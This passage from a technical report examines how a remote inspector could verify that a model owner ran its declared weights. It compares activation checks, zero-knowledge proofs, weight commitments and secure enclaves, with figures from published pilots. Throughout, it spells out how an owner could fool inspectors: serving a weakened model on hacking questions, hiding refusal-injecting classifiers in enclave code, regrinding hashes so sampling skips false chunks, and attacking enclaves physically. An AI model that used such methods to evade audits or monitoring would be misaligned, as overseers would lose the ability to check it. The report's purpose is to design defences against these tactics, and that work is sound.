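But a foreign inspector doesn't have a copy. Karvonen and colleagues say plainly that their methods can't verify a company that keeps its weights secret. The other schemes have similar requirements:

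| Scheme | What the owner returns | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | a copy of the model |
| Activation-DiFR | a few numbers per token | a copy of the model |
| Token-DiFR | the text | a copy of the model and the seed |
| SVIP | about 4 kilobytes per prompt | small networks trained earlier on the model's hidden states |

SVIP comes closest to what an inspector needs, because nobody has to run the large model during the check. But someone trustworthy must first have had access to the real model to train the small networks. If the owner supplied hidden states from B for that training, the check would later pass as long as the owner kept running B.

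### Consistency checks without the weights

An inspector without a copy of the model can still test whether the results could all come from one network. For example, in a model that reads from left to right, later words can't affect earlier ones, so the vectors for "The capital of France is" must stay the same, apart from rounding, when the inspector adds text after the phrase. In Llama, the starting vector $h_0$ for "is" must be the same in every prompt.

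The final step of the model allows another check. The difference between two tokens' scores is a fixed linear function of the last hidden vector, after rescaling:

$$\ell_i - \ell_j = (w_i - w_j) \cdot \text{LN}(h_{32})$$

The inspector doesn't know $w_i - w_j$, but can estimate its 4,096 entries from somewhat more than 4,096 positions and then predict the difference between the two tokens' scores at new positions. If the owner combined real scores with vectors from harmless text, the predictions would fail. Checking one pair of tokens reveals little of $W_U$, only the difference between two of its rows.

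A stronger check swaps in the hidden states of a whole prompt. It works like activation patching, but replaces every position at one layer:

1. The inspector runs prompt $Y$ and downloads its vectors at layer 16, along with the model's scores for the next token. For a 20-token prompt, the vectors take up about 164 kilobytes.
2. The inspector runs a different prompt, $X$, that has the same number of tokens.
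3. After layer 16, the inspector replaces the vectors at all 20 positions with the ones downloaded from $Y$.
4. The model must now give the same next-token scores as it did for $Y$, apart from rounding.

This works because the later layers receive nothing from $X$ except the vectors the inspector has replaced. The prompts must be the same length so that each vector stays in its original position. The inspector should compare only the scores from this one run, because if the model continued generating text, the early layers would still use what they had stored from $X$, and the answer could change.

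If the owner had sent vectors from a harmless text in step 1, the scores in step 4 would match that text, not $Y$. But an owner who recognises the returned vectors could repeat the old scores. To prevent this, the inspector can add small random changes to the vectors and insert the same changed set into two different prompts. Both runs must give the same scores, and the owner has no stored scores to repeat. The easiest way to pass many such tests is to run a real network.

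That network could still be the wrong one. Write $L$ for the first 16 layers and $U$ for the rest, so the model's output for $Y$ is $U(L(Y))$. Suppose the owner honestly runs the weaker model B throughout. The inspector downloads $L_B(Y)$, puts it into the run on $X$, and gets

$$U_B(L_B(Y)),$$

which is exactly B's output for $Y$. The equation holds for any network of this type, good or bad, so B passes every time. It passes the simpler checks as well, because B also reads from left to right and has its own fixed starting vectors and final matrix.

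The swap is more useful against an owner who uses A for most questions and B for questions about hacking. If the inspector takes vectors from a cookery question and inserts them into a hacking question, B's later layers will process vectors that A's early layers produced. The scores may then differ from A's original scores for the cookery question. To be safe, the owner would have to use B for everything. That could be inconvenient if B is weaker in general, but it has very little downside if B is a copy of A that lacks only A's hacking ability.

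### Who could hold a copy

Wang and colleagues' VeriLLM shares the rechecking among many computers that hold the same open model. The computer that answers a prompt commits to its hidden states by hashing each number in a vector, then hashing the results in pairs until one short value, the Merkle root, is left. It can later reveal any one of 4,096 numbers along with 12 hashes, which let anyone confirm that the number has not changed since the commitment.

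Other randomly chosen computers recompute the hidden states and commit to their results before they see the original ones. A public random draw then picks some positions. Everyone must reveal their numbers at those positions, and a program compares them, allowing for rounding differences. This also catches checkers who approve an answer without doing the work. Participants put down a deposit, which they lose if the program finds that they cheated.

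VeriLLM assumes that most checkers in the whole network are honest. Two rival states can't settle a dispute by majority vote, and losing a deposit wouldn't deter either of them. A secret model also can't be copied onto many computers. But an inspection could use VeriLLM's order of events, with the owner committing to all its vectors before the inspector chooses which ones to recheck.

A single neutral holder could do the rechecking. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest small computing clusters that both sides physically secure, where checkers can rerun work that a state has declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a similar data centre that would report only short answers to agreed questions. For a remote inspection, the owner would load the declared weights into the cluster, which would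 rerun a sample of the inspector's experiments and report whether the results matched.

A 70-billion-parameter model fits on a single server, but getting both sides to trust the building, the chips and the guards is difficult. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* compares the secrecy that model weights might need to the secrecy around where nuclear weapons are kept. Baker and colleagues list trusted clusters among the things that still have to be built.

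If such a cluster existed, the inspector could run many of the experiments there instead of on the owner's machines. The owner wouldn't have to see the tests, provided the cluster kept them private. The owner's hardware would still be useful for jobs too big for the cluster, such as long training runs, and the inspector could use the cluster to spot-check those.

The owner also decides which weights to load. If it loads B and runs B for the inspector, every fingerprint will match. Finding an undeclared model requires evidence from outside the experiment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a hash of all the traffic in and out of a data centre. The owner would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. If its staff were using the stronger model C in the same building, the owner would have to explain their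 requests and C's answers too. The records wouldn't cover a second building that the inspector didn't know about.

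## Zero-knowledge proofs that the declared weights were used

A cryptographic proof lets others check an owner's results without the weights leaving the owner's machines, whereas a neutral cluster needs a copy of the weights to recheck them. The owner publishes a short value that commits it to a specific set of weights, then sends each activation or answer with a proof that those weights produced it. These proofs used to be far too slow for large models, but by late 2026 a single GPU could prove a run of a 32-billion-parameter model in about a minute and a half.

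### Fixing the weights in advance

The simplest commitment is a hash. The owner feeds the whole weights file into a hash function and publishes the 32-byte output. Nobody knows how to find a second file with the same hash, so the owner can't swap the weights later. Cryptographers call this property binding.

A commitment to a secret model should also be hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about the weights. A plain hash isn't quite hiding, because a rival could hash every public model and find out whether the secret one is a copy. Mixing a secret random number into the file before hashing prevents this.

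An inspector who has only a returned vector and a hash of the weights can't tell whether those weights produced the vector.

### Freivalds' check

It helps to begin with an inspector who can see a weight matrix but doesn't want to repeat the whole multiplication. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, describe a shortcut that the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. The owner claims that $Y = WX$. The inspector picks a random row of numbers $r$ and checks only whether

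$$rY = (rW)X.$$

Suppose the matrices are

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 5 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad WX = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 11 \\ 11 & 19 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the owner returns a $Y$ with 20 in the bottom right corner instead of 19. The inspector picks $r = (3, 5)$ and gets

$$rW = (21, 23), \qquad (rW)X = (67, 128), \qquad rY = (67, 133).$$

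The last two don't match, so $Y$ is wrong. The check would have missed this error only if the second number in $r$ had been 0. If the inspector draws each number in $r$ from about two billion possibilities and does the arithmetic modulo a prime of that size, the chance of missing any given error is at most about one in two billion.

The owner must not know $r$ before returning $Y$. Otherwise it could add 5 to the top of a column of $Y$ and subtract 3 from the bottom, and the check would still pass because $3 \times 5 - 5 \times 3 = 0$.

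Multiplying a matrix of realistic size, 4,096 by 4,096, by the vectors for 4,096 tokens takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the check takes about 50 million.

### When the inspector can't see the matrix

The inspector needs only $rW$ for this check, not $W$. The owner could calculate $(21, 23)$ and send the result, but could also make those numbers up. Lim and Yong point out that a commitment alone doesn't solve this, because the inspector can't see the weights and so can't do the multiplication.

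Polynomial commitments let the owner prove the value of a weighted sum of the committed numbers, using multipliers the inspector chose at random. The owner can therefore prove that $rW$ came from the committed matrix. But 4,096 independent values of $rW$ would reveal the whole matrix, just as enough recorded pairs of activations would.

A zero-knowledge proof removes this leak. The owner masks the values it sends, so the inspector learns that the equation holds and nothing else about the weights. In practice, the owner and inspector use a procedure called sumcheck, which *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains as a series of short rounds. In each round, the inspector sends a random number, the owner replies with a small polynomial, and the number of terms left to check halves. A sum over the matrix's 16.8 million weights takes at most 24 rounds.

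Steps like softmax are awkward to write as sums and products, so the two sides agree on a table of correct inputs and outputs. The owner then proves that every pair it used is in the table. Many systems replace the inspector's random numbers with a hash of what the owner has sent so far, so that anyone can check the proof later.

To prove a hidden state instead of an answer, the owner has to reveal an intermediate value from the run. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer separately and links the layers with commitments to the vectors that pass between them. In a 32-layer model, the owner could open the commitment to the vector after layer 16 and supply proofs for only the first 16 layers. This would take about half as much proving as a full answer.

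### From 13 billion parameters to 400 billion

In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) presented what they believed was the first zero-knowledge system built specifically for large language models. They imagined a regulator sending prompts to a company that keeps its weights secret but has published its architecture. For a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, zkLLM took 986 seconds to commit to the weights and 803 seconds to prove one forward pass. Each proof was under 200 kilobytes and took a few seconds to check.

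According to Xia and colleagues, zkLLM takes 803 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove a pass over 2,048 tokens. An owner who already has the finished answer can prove all of it in one pass, at roughly 0.4 seconds per token. Karvonen and colleagues repeat a much higher estimate, that a 2,000-token answer would take 23 days of committing and 18 days of proving. That estimate multiplies both the proving time and the commitment time by 2,000, even though the owner commits to a model only once.

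Later systems covered more of the process on much smaller models. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) proved a run of GPT-2 in under 25 seconds. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proved whole generated answers, at about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and 86 for Gemma 3 (270 million). Xia and colleagues list the hardware as ordinary CPU servers. Checking a proof took 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the proving over several machines raised the speed to 1,855 tokens a minute.

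Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, but cost 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. Sable isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 such proofs would leak a closed model's weights, and intends the system for open models.

Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that does hide the weights. It proved runs of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token. One H100 GPU handled about 111 tokens a second in batches. By default, each proof checks only one output token, the model's top choice after 1,024 tokens.

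| System | Largest model | Proving speed | Hardware | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | one A100 GPU | yes |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | 86 tokens a minute | CPU server | yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | one RTX PRO 6000 GPU | no |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | about 111 tokens a second | one H100 GPU | yes |

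Such delays matter much less to an inspector than to a company that answers millions of customers. If an audit covers 3,000 conversations of 500 tokens each, and several conversations can share a run, one GPU would need about a week with zkLLM or about nine and a half hours with Sable. At Sable's price, the proofs would cost less than $25. They would total about 50 gigabytes, so an owner with a one-gigabyte output limit would have to exempt them from it, which is hard to justify for proofs that leak information.

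### Checking only part of the run

Owners can save time by proving a random sample of the work. Lim and Yong divided a run of Llama 2 70B into 163 chunks. The owner commits to the values that pass between chunks, and only then finds out which ones it has to prove. Proving five chunks took 1,259 seconds on a CPU server with two terabytes of memory. Two of the five are always the chunks at the beginning and end, so the sample covers three of the other 161. If one of those is false, the chance of catching it is

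$$\frac{3}{161} \approx 1.9\%.$$

It would take 160 separate audits of the same false chunk to have a 95% chance of detecting it. If a hash of the owner's commitments picks the sample, the owner can also cheat by making small changes until the hash picks harmless chunks. On GPT-2 each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. The inspector can prevent this by supplying a random number after the owner has committed.

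Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, drop the full proof altogether. The owner commits to the weights once and to every activation of each run. The inspector picks a random number in the output, and the owner reveals that number, the activations that feed into it and the weights that connect them. The inspector checks one small sum,

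$$a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\, a_i\Big),$$

where $\phi$ is the model's nonlinear function. The inspector then picks one of the $a_i$ and repeats the check on it, and so on back to the input. A full path works better than a few isolated checks because two models often differ noticeably only in their later layers.

This approach cut the owner's proving time from minutes to milliseconds on ordinary hardware, in tests that included Llama 2 7B. But its guarantee, which Anchuri and colleagues call other-model soundness, is weaker. The check is meant to catch an owner who ran a model that behaves very differently from the declared one. It isn't guaranteed to catch an owner who fabricates activations by a more sophisticated method, although the attacks they tried all failed. They leave full protection for language models as an open problem.

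Their tests compared models with very different behaviour, so they offer little reassurance about model B, the copy of A that differs only on hacking. The method also reveals weights. If each check opens one random row of a matrix with 4,096 rows, then 4,096 checks reveal about 63% of the matrix. Anchuri and colleagues suggest ways to add zero knowledge to the method, though these would make it slower.

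### Proving a probe, an edit or a training run

An inspector usually wants more than the model's ordinary answers. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents a protocol for this called ZkAudit. The model's owner commits to its training data and weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can then send any function $F(\text{data}, \text{weights})$, and the owner returns the result with a proof that it ran $F$ on the committed data and weights. The auditor learns the model's architecture but not its weights.

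Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried this on image classifiers and a film recommender. Checking a set of training images for copies of someone's work cost $108. Checking whether the recommender was suppressing an item cost between $0.42 and $10.59, depending on the precision. The audit closest to an intervention changed the recommender's inputs or training settings and measured the effect. It required proving the training twice and cost $8,456.

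In principle, $F$ could be a probe on a language model. For a probe with direction $v$ and offset $b$, reading layer 16 on a text $x$, the owner would prove the value of

$$F = v \cdot h_{16}(x) + b.$$

This edit adds only 4,096 multiplications to a run that involves billions. Removing a refusal direction once in each of 32 layers adds about 262,000 per token, which is still negligible. A proof of the edited run would show that the owner had applied the edit. But the language-model systems described here have proved ordinary runs, and someone would still have to build and test a version that accepts edits.

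To keep a probe secret, the inspector can ask the owner to send the raw activation vector and prove that it came from the declared weights, instead of proving the probe's score. The inspector then applies the probe on its own computers.

Proofs can also cover fine-tuning, which would address the concern that an owner trains a weaker model than the one it declared. Xia and colleagues list VeriLoRA, which takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one step of adapter training on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. Proving a step takes about a thousand times as long as running it, but an inspector who needs only 100 steps would wait three to seven hours.

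### The whole-number version of the model

These proofs need exact arithmetic, so zkLLM, Sable and the others first convert the model to whole numbers, which changes it slightly. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions, and Lim and Yong report about 85% for the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama. The effect on ability seems small. Solberg found that the conversion changed two Qwen3 models' scores on MMLU and on maths word problems by less than two percentage points.

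A careless or dishonest conversion could do far more damage. In Lim and Yong's early experiments, the converted TinyLlama produced nonsense because the software had reduced its main hidden state to 12 bits. An owner could commit to a badly converted model and then correctly prove that this model can't break into networks. The inspector should therefore compare the converted model with the public product on harmless tasks before treating any failure as evidence about the product.

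The inspector also has to trust the proof system. Some systems depend on public parameters, and whoever generated them may be able to forge proofs. Lim and Yong used test parameters for their measurements and warn that these parameters aren't secure. ZkAudit can use parameters from a public ceremony with more than 75 participants, and those parameters are safe if at least one participant was honest. Rival states could each take part in such a ceremony, or use a system like zkLLM whose commitments don't need one.

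### The committed model and the one in use

Even a perfect proof ties the result only to the weights the owner committed to. Lim and Yong write that a commitment "binds particular weights, not a marketing name". An owner could commit to one model and give its customers another, and still honestly prove all of the committed model's answers and activations. Anchuri and colleagues call one version of this fairwashing, where a company shows auditors an unbiased model and gives its users a biased one.

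One remedy is to require the owner to commit to the weights long before an inspection. If the owner had to register a commitment when it finished training A in March, it can't fine-tune A into B after an inspection is announced in September, because B won't match the commitment. The register must allow only one commitment for each named version, or the owner could register both models and choose between them later, and it must have a new entry for every update. Early commitment stops an owner who reacts to the inspection, but not one who registered B in March.

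The inspector can catch some of those owners by comparing the commitment with the public product. People working for the inspector ask the product questions from ordinary accounts and keep the answers. The owner must then prove what probability the committed model gives to each word in those answers. The inspector can't expect an exact match, because the product samples at random and the whole-number version of the model differs from the product. But if the committed model gives these words a lower probability, on average, than it gives the words it generates itself, another model may have written them.

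A hidden system prompt can spoil this comparison, so the owner has to commit to the prompt as well. If B differs from A only on hacking, their answers will match on every other topic, so the inspector would need the product's answers about hacking, which its safeguards are likely to block.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes proofs for the replies that ordinary customers receive. The owner commits to the weights it actually serves, their number format, the hidden prompts and the rule for choosing words. The model runs as usual in floating-point arithmetic, and a separate program later proves a random sample of the computation. If any customer can ask for a proof, the owner can't easily keep one model for inspectors and another for everyone else.

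At its default settings, however, Song's design lets an owner falsify just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the words, in every reply. Lowering the limit to 10% makes proofs take about 6.6 times as much work. Even then, the owner could replace the first few words of a 300-word answer with "I can't help with that" and let the real model continue, probably with a refusal. Song explicitly excludes such small-scale tampering from the system's protections.

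It is also early work by one independent researcher. The main test took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The argument that the faster version hides all its secrets is unfinished.

Model C, the stronger model that only the owner's staff use, has no public answers to compare and no commitment unless the owner makes one. An agreement could require a commitment for every model trained with more than a set amount of computing. Leaving C off the register would then itself violate the agreement, but the proofs wouldn't reveal the omission.

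## Secure enclaves on the owner's premises

A zero-knowledge proof can show that the owner used the committed weights, but the owner still reads every question the inspector asks. A secure enclave could hide the questions from the owner and the weights from the inspector. It is an isolated part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so the machine's operators can't read what is inside. The owner would load its weights, the inspector would load its tests, and only a result that both had agreed to release would come out. The model runs normally inside the enclave, which avoids most of the computation a proof requires.

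In return, both sides have to trust the hardware. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say in *Double Blind Evals* that the company running the machine could cheat only by colluding with the chip's manufacturer. That may satisfy a business that rents computers from a cloud provider, but it is much less reassuring if the host is a rival state that keeps the machine in its own building.

### From start-up to a released result

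Suppose an owner has declared model A, and an inspector has 500 secret questions about breaking into computer networks. A session would go like this:

1. The two sides agree on the software that will run in the enclave. Each builds it from source code and calculates its hash.
2. The enclave starts. Each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the program that runs the test.
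3. The enclave creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. The private key never leaves it.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the hashes, the public key and a random number that the person checking has just supplied. This is attestation.
5. The owner and the inspector each check a report. If it matches what they expect, the owner sends the encrypted weights and the inspector sends the encrypted questions.
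6. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases the agreed result, with a signed statement that links it to the hashes of the model and the test. It then shuts down and erases everything.

A chip can record the whole start-up sequence in one running hash. If $s_i$ is the software in layer $i$ and $H$ is the hash function, then

$$m_i = H(m_{i-1}, s_i).$$

Changing any layer changes every value after it, so an altered operating system would give a different final hash even if the test program was untouched.

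The signature depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer puts into each chip. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The random number stops the host from reusing an old report. Including the public key in the report stops the host from showing a genuine report from one machine and having the secrets sent to another.

To send the weights, the owner uses the enclave's public key $pk$ to create a temporary key $k$ and a locked copy of it, $c$. The owner encrypts the weights with $k$ and sends them along with $c$. Only the enclave has the private key $sk$ that unlocks the copy:

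$$(k, c) = \text{Encapsulate}(pk), \qquad k = \text{Decapsulate}(sk, c)$$

The inspector does the same for the questions, with a different temporary key.

A matching hash shows that the software hasn't changed, but not that it is safe. The inspector also needs to read the source code and confirm that building it produces this hash. Trask and colleagues therefore want builds that anyone can reproduce, so that a single honest person who gets a different hash can expose a substitution. The lowest layers of the chip's software are secret, so everyone has to trust the manufacturer for those.

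Mistakes are easy to make when building an enclave. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of the enclaves, also called trusted execution environments (TEEs), that Meta built to run AI on private messages. The auditors found several flaws that compromised users' privacy, and Meta fixed them. They warn that any input the enclave doesn't measure can become a weakness.

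The two sides also have to decide which results the enclave may release. In a British pilot of international data sharing, an enclave added up statistics from two sites without showing either side the other's raw numbers. According to the Government Digital Service (2025), the system also added random noise to the totals and hid any result below 5. An AI inspection could similarly release the share of questions the model answered correctly, but none of its answers.

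### The 2024 pilot with GPT-2

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tested an enclave in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of a public biology dataset, CAMEL-bio, stood in for the institute's private tests.

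The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, using an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU. A researcher wrote the test using mock versions of the model and the data. After staff on both sides read and approved the code, the real model and data went into the enclave, and the researcher received the result.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the total. People spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. A larger model would change these proportions, but half an hour of approvals for every small experiment would be a serious obstacle to research on a model's internals.

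The pilot covered only ordinary model answers. It also left the model's architecture visible to the researcher, which didn't matter for GPT-2 but would matter for a secret model. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 test didn't reach the main goal of protecting two organisations' real secrets.

### Attestable Audits

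In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype at Cambridge and ran larger tests in it. They put Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, into an enclave on Amazon's cloud. The model answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU; XSum, a news summary task; and ToxicChat, which includes attempts to make a model produce abusive text. All three tested the model's answers, not its activations.

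They compared the enclave with two ordinary processor set-ups and a GPU. The GPU ran the model with 16-bit weights.

| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU score | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary similarity score | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
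| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

By the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but by the same prices that is the ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave.

Most of the slowdown came from running a language model without a GPU. The enclave was only 10% slower than an ordinary processor with the same number of cores, though it needed a larger machine, which doubled the price. At this speed, 3,000 answers of 500 tokens each would take more than nine days. zkLLM would take about a week to prove the same amount of text from a larger model, although it has a GPU and starts from finished answers.

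An enclave with a GPU should be much faster. Schnabl and colleagues expect a finished system to cost as little as 5 times as much as ordinary GPU use, and both OpenMined reports put the GPU's performance loss below 5%. The 2026 report takes its figure from Nvidia, and none of the three projects measured the slowdown. Memory is a harder limit. The H100 in the 2026 project has 80 gigabytes, and a 70-billion-parameter model needs 140. Larger models would need enclaves that span several GPUs, and the 2024 pilot team warns that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal details of the model.

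The most useful part of the Cambridge design comes after the audit. The enclave publishes a signed record that links the hash of the weights and the hash of the test to the score. A customer can later connect to another enclave that refuses to load weights with any other hash. The customer encrypts each prompt for that enclave, so only the audited model can answer it. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix leaves the score out of the data the chip signs. A real system would have to include it, or somebody could attach a false score to a genuine signature.)

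This gives stronger evidence than a commitment does that the declared model is the one in use. But Yuan, Campoy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trust, but Verify* that a company can run a model in an enclave and still answer the public's requests with something else. The Cambridge design prevents this only for customers who encrypt their prompts for the enclave and check its report. It also cannot reveal an undeclared model such as C.

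### The first test with real secrets

In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had put a private model into an enclave with other organisations' private tests. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was one of Google's smaller models and ran on Google's cloud, using an Intel processor and one H100 GPU.

AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, supplied prompts from a reserve that no model had processed. The prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI's staff judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate set of prompts about harmful content in Singapore. As in 2024, the tests used only prompts and answers.

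Both sides may also have code they want to hide. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side redact parts of its code, provided the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Google found it too difficult to rewrite Gemini's software this way, so nobody outside Google could fully inspect it, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted.

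Google owned the model, ran the building and helped verify the enclave. Its services signed and verified the attestation report, and outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical copy. Trask and colleagues disclose all this and plan to improve it. The pilot is good evidence that two organisations can agree to use an enclave, but the secrecy of AVERI's prompts still depended on Google's honesty.

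Even a complete list of approved functions wouldn't guarantee genuine results. The functions that run a neural network can also run a small classifier that detects questions about hacking and replaces the answers with refusals. This code would follow the rules because it would never send data out of the enclave. An inspector measuring a dangerous ability therefore needs to see how the answers are produced, or test the hidden code in other ways, such as by swapping one prompt's hidden states into another's run.

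### Putting a probe or an edit inside

Running a probe in an enclave would mostly require software work. The program that runs the model would have to expose the model's hidden states, as NNsight does for open models. The 2024 pilot team suggested adding NNsight, partly so that researchers could propose tests without seeing the whole architecture. Both sides would have to review the added code, and the chip would have to include it in the hashes.

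The inspector could send the probe as data instead of code. Suppose a public program in the enclave reads the activation $h$ at a layer the inspector chooses and calculates

$$\text{score} = v \cdot h + b.$$

The owner can read and approve this program. The direction $v$, the offset $b$, the choice of layer and the test texts all arrive encrypted. For Llama 3.1 8B, the direction takes about 8 kilobytes. An edit would work the same way, with an encrypted list of layers, positions and directions to add or remove.

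With an enclave, a remote inspector would no longer have to choose between showing the probe to the owner and downloading the raw vectors to run it elsewhere. For 10,000 texts, those vectors come to 82 megabytes. Inside an enclave, the owner wouldn't see the probe, and the inspector would receive only 10,000 scores, about 20 kilobytes. A dishonest inspector could choose $v$ to copy out single entries of $h$, but a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix takes up about 34 megabytes, as much as the scores from some 1,700 such experiments. The owner could prevent copying on that scale by limiting total output.

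Secret tests also make it harder for the owner to cheat selectively, but only if the inspector can read all the code in the enclave, because hidden code could still pick out the questions about hacking. Without hidden code, the owner can't run the real model on questions about cookery and a weakened copy on questions about hacking, apply an edit only when the result won't matter, or refuse a question because of its content. To use the weakened copy at all, the owner would have to load it for every question, and its hash wouldn't match a commitment made before the inspection.

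Training a probe inside the enclave would require little beyond storage for the vectors. Fine-tuning would need more memory and a longer session, and the enclave would have to erase the tuned weights at the end. The owner might still object to approving a program without knowing what the inspector will do with it, especially if an edit can remove the model's refusals. Releasing only scores would also help with this, because the inspector would never receive the dangerous answers.

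### When the host is the adversary

All of this works only if the people who have the machine can't extract secrets from its chip. In 2025, researchers showed that physical access to a server can defeat the confidential-computing protections in current chips. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* names products from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, and both OpenMined pilots used chips of these types.

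The manufacturers don't treat this as a fault they have to fix. AMD says in its security notice *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments* (2025) that it doesn't plan any mitigation because physical attacks are outside what the product is meant to resist. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). It also describes its memory encryption as giving only limited protection against someone with physical access.

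That position makes some sense for the cloud, where the main worry is a hacker or a dishonest administrator working remotely. A cloud company's guards and cameras also protect its customers from anyone who tries to reach the hardware, but in an inspection between states, the guards work for the inspected party.

Newer hardware hasn't clearly changed this. A mid-2026 Intel document lists memory encryption with an integrity check meant to detect altered data. But the document covers protections going back to Intel's third-generation server chips, so the listing isn't evidence that Intel was responding to the 2025 finding. According to the hardware site ServeTheHome, Intel's next server chip, due in 2027, includes a memory-encryption engine. The chips the researchers defeated also encrypt their memory, so that feature alone is no reason to trust the new chip to resist attacks by its host.

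Several claims about enclaves therefore need correcting. In April 2025, Yuan and colleagues wrote that an operator can't fake an attestation, and Schnabl and colleagues counted on memory encryption to stop physical attackers. Both papers came out before the finding. After the finding, Trask and colleagues claimed that cheating requires collusion with the manufacturer, but this is true only if the host can't or won't attack the machine physically.

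Keeping the enclave on the owner's premises leaves the weights as safe as before, but the owner might read the inspector's tests or falsify the results. If the enclave were on the inspector's premises, the owner would risk losing the weights.

Rival states may distrust the manufacturer as well. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies. If the United States owned the model, a Chinese inspector would have to believe that none of them would help the US government cheat, for instance by certifying a false chip.

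Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers. This makes the result more reliable but the secrets less safe, because one broken enclave is enough to leak them. Suppose there are three manufacturers, and each chip has an independent 10% chance of being compromised. The chances are then

$$\text{all three results false: } 0.1^3 = 0.1\%, \qquad \text{at least one leak: } 1 - 0.9^3 \approx 27\%.$$

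A host with physical access to all three machines could attack them all, so the chances wouldn't be independent and the gain in reliability would be smaller.

### Guarding the machine together

One response is to take the machine out of the host's sole control, as in the jointly secured clusters that Baker and colleagues propose for verifying international agreements. The cluster could be in a third country or in a locked room in the owner's building that nobody may enter without guards from both sides. The owner might prefer the locked room because the weights would never leave its premises.

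An enclave would still be useful in either place, because anyone trying to steal the weights or read the tests would have to get past the guards and then defeat the chip. The two sides could also buy the parts separately, or choose them together from ordinary shops, so that neither could tamper with them in advance.

These clusters are still proposals. Cloud enclaves are already on sale, and other groups are developing uses for them. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on tests that protect both sides' data. Anthropic is researching servers that must be verified as trustworthy before they can read data, partly to protect its own weights from theft. Neither project involves two hostile states jointly guarding a room. Brundage and colleagues define levels of audit and urge leading companies to start piloting the two highest now, so that the methods are ready when needed.

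Another reply is a tamper-evident enclosure, a sealed case that shows whether anyone has opened it. Nuclear inspectors already use seals on containers and equipment. A case for an AI server is harder to design, because the machine needs cooling, several kilowatts of power and a network connection, and each opening for these is a possible way in. A seal also reveals tampering only after it has happened, so it protects results better than secrets. If inspectors find the seal broken, they can throw out the results and repeat the test, but they can't take back any questions the owner has seen.

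The inspector could also pick machines at random and have experts take some of them apart. Suppose the owner has a large stock of identical servers and has tampered with a fraction $f$ of them. The inspector chooses ten, has nine examined and uses the last one for the test. The owner gets away with it if the last server is altered and the other nine are clean:

$$f(1-f)^9$$

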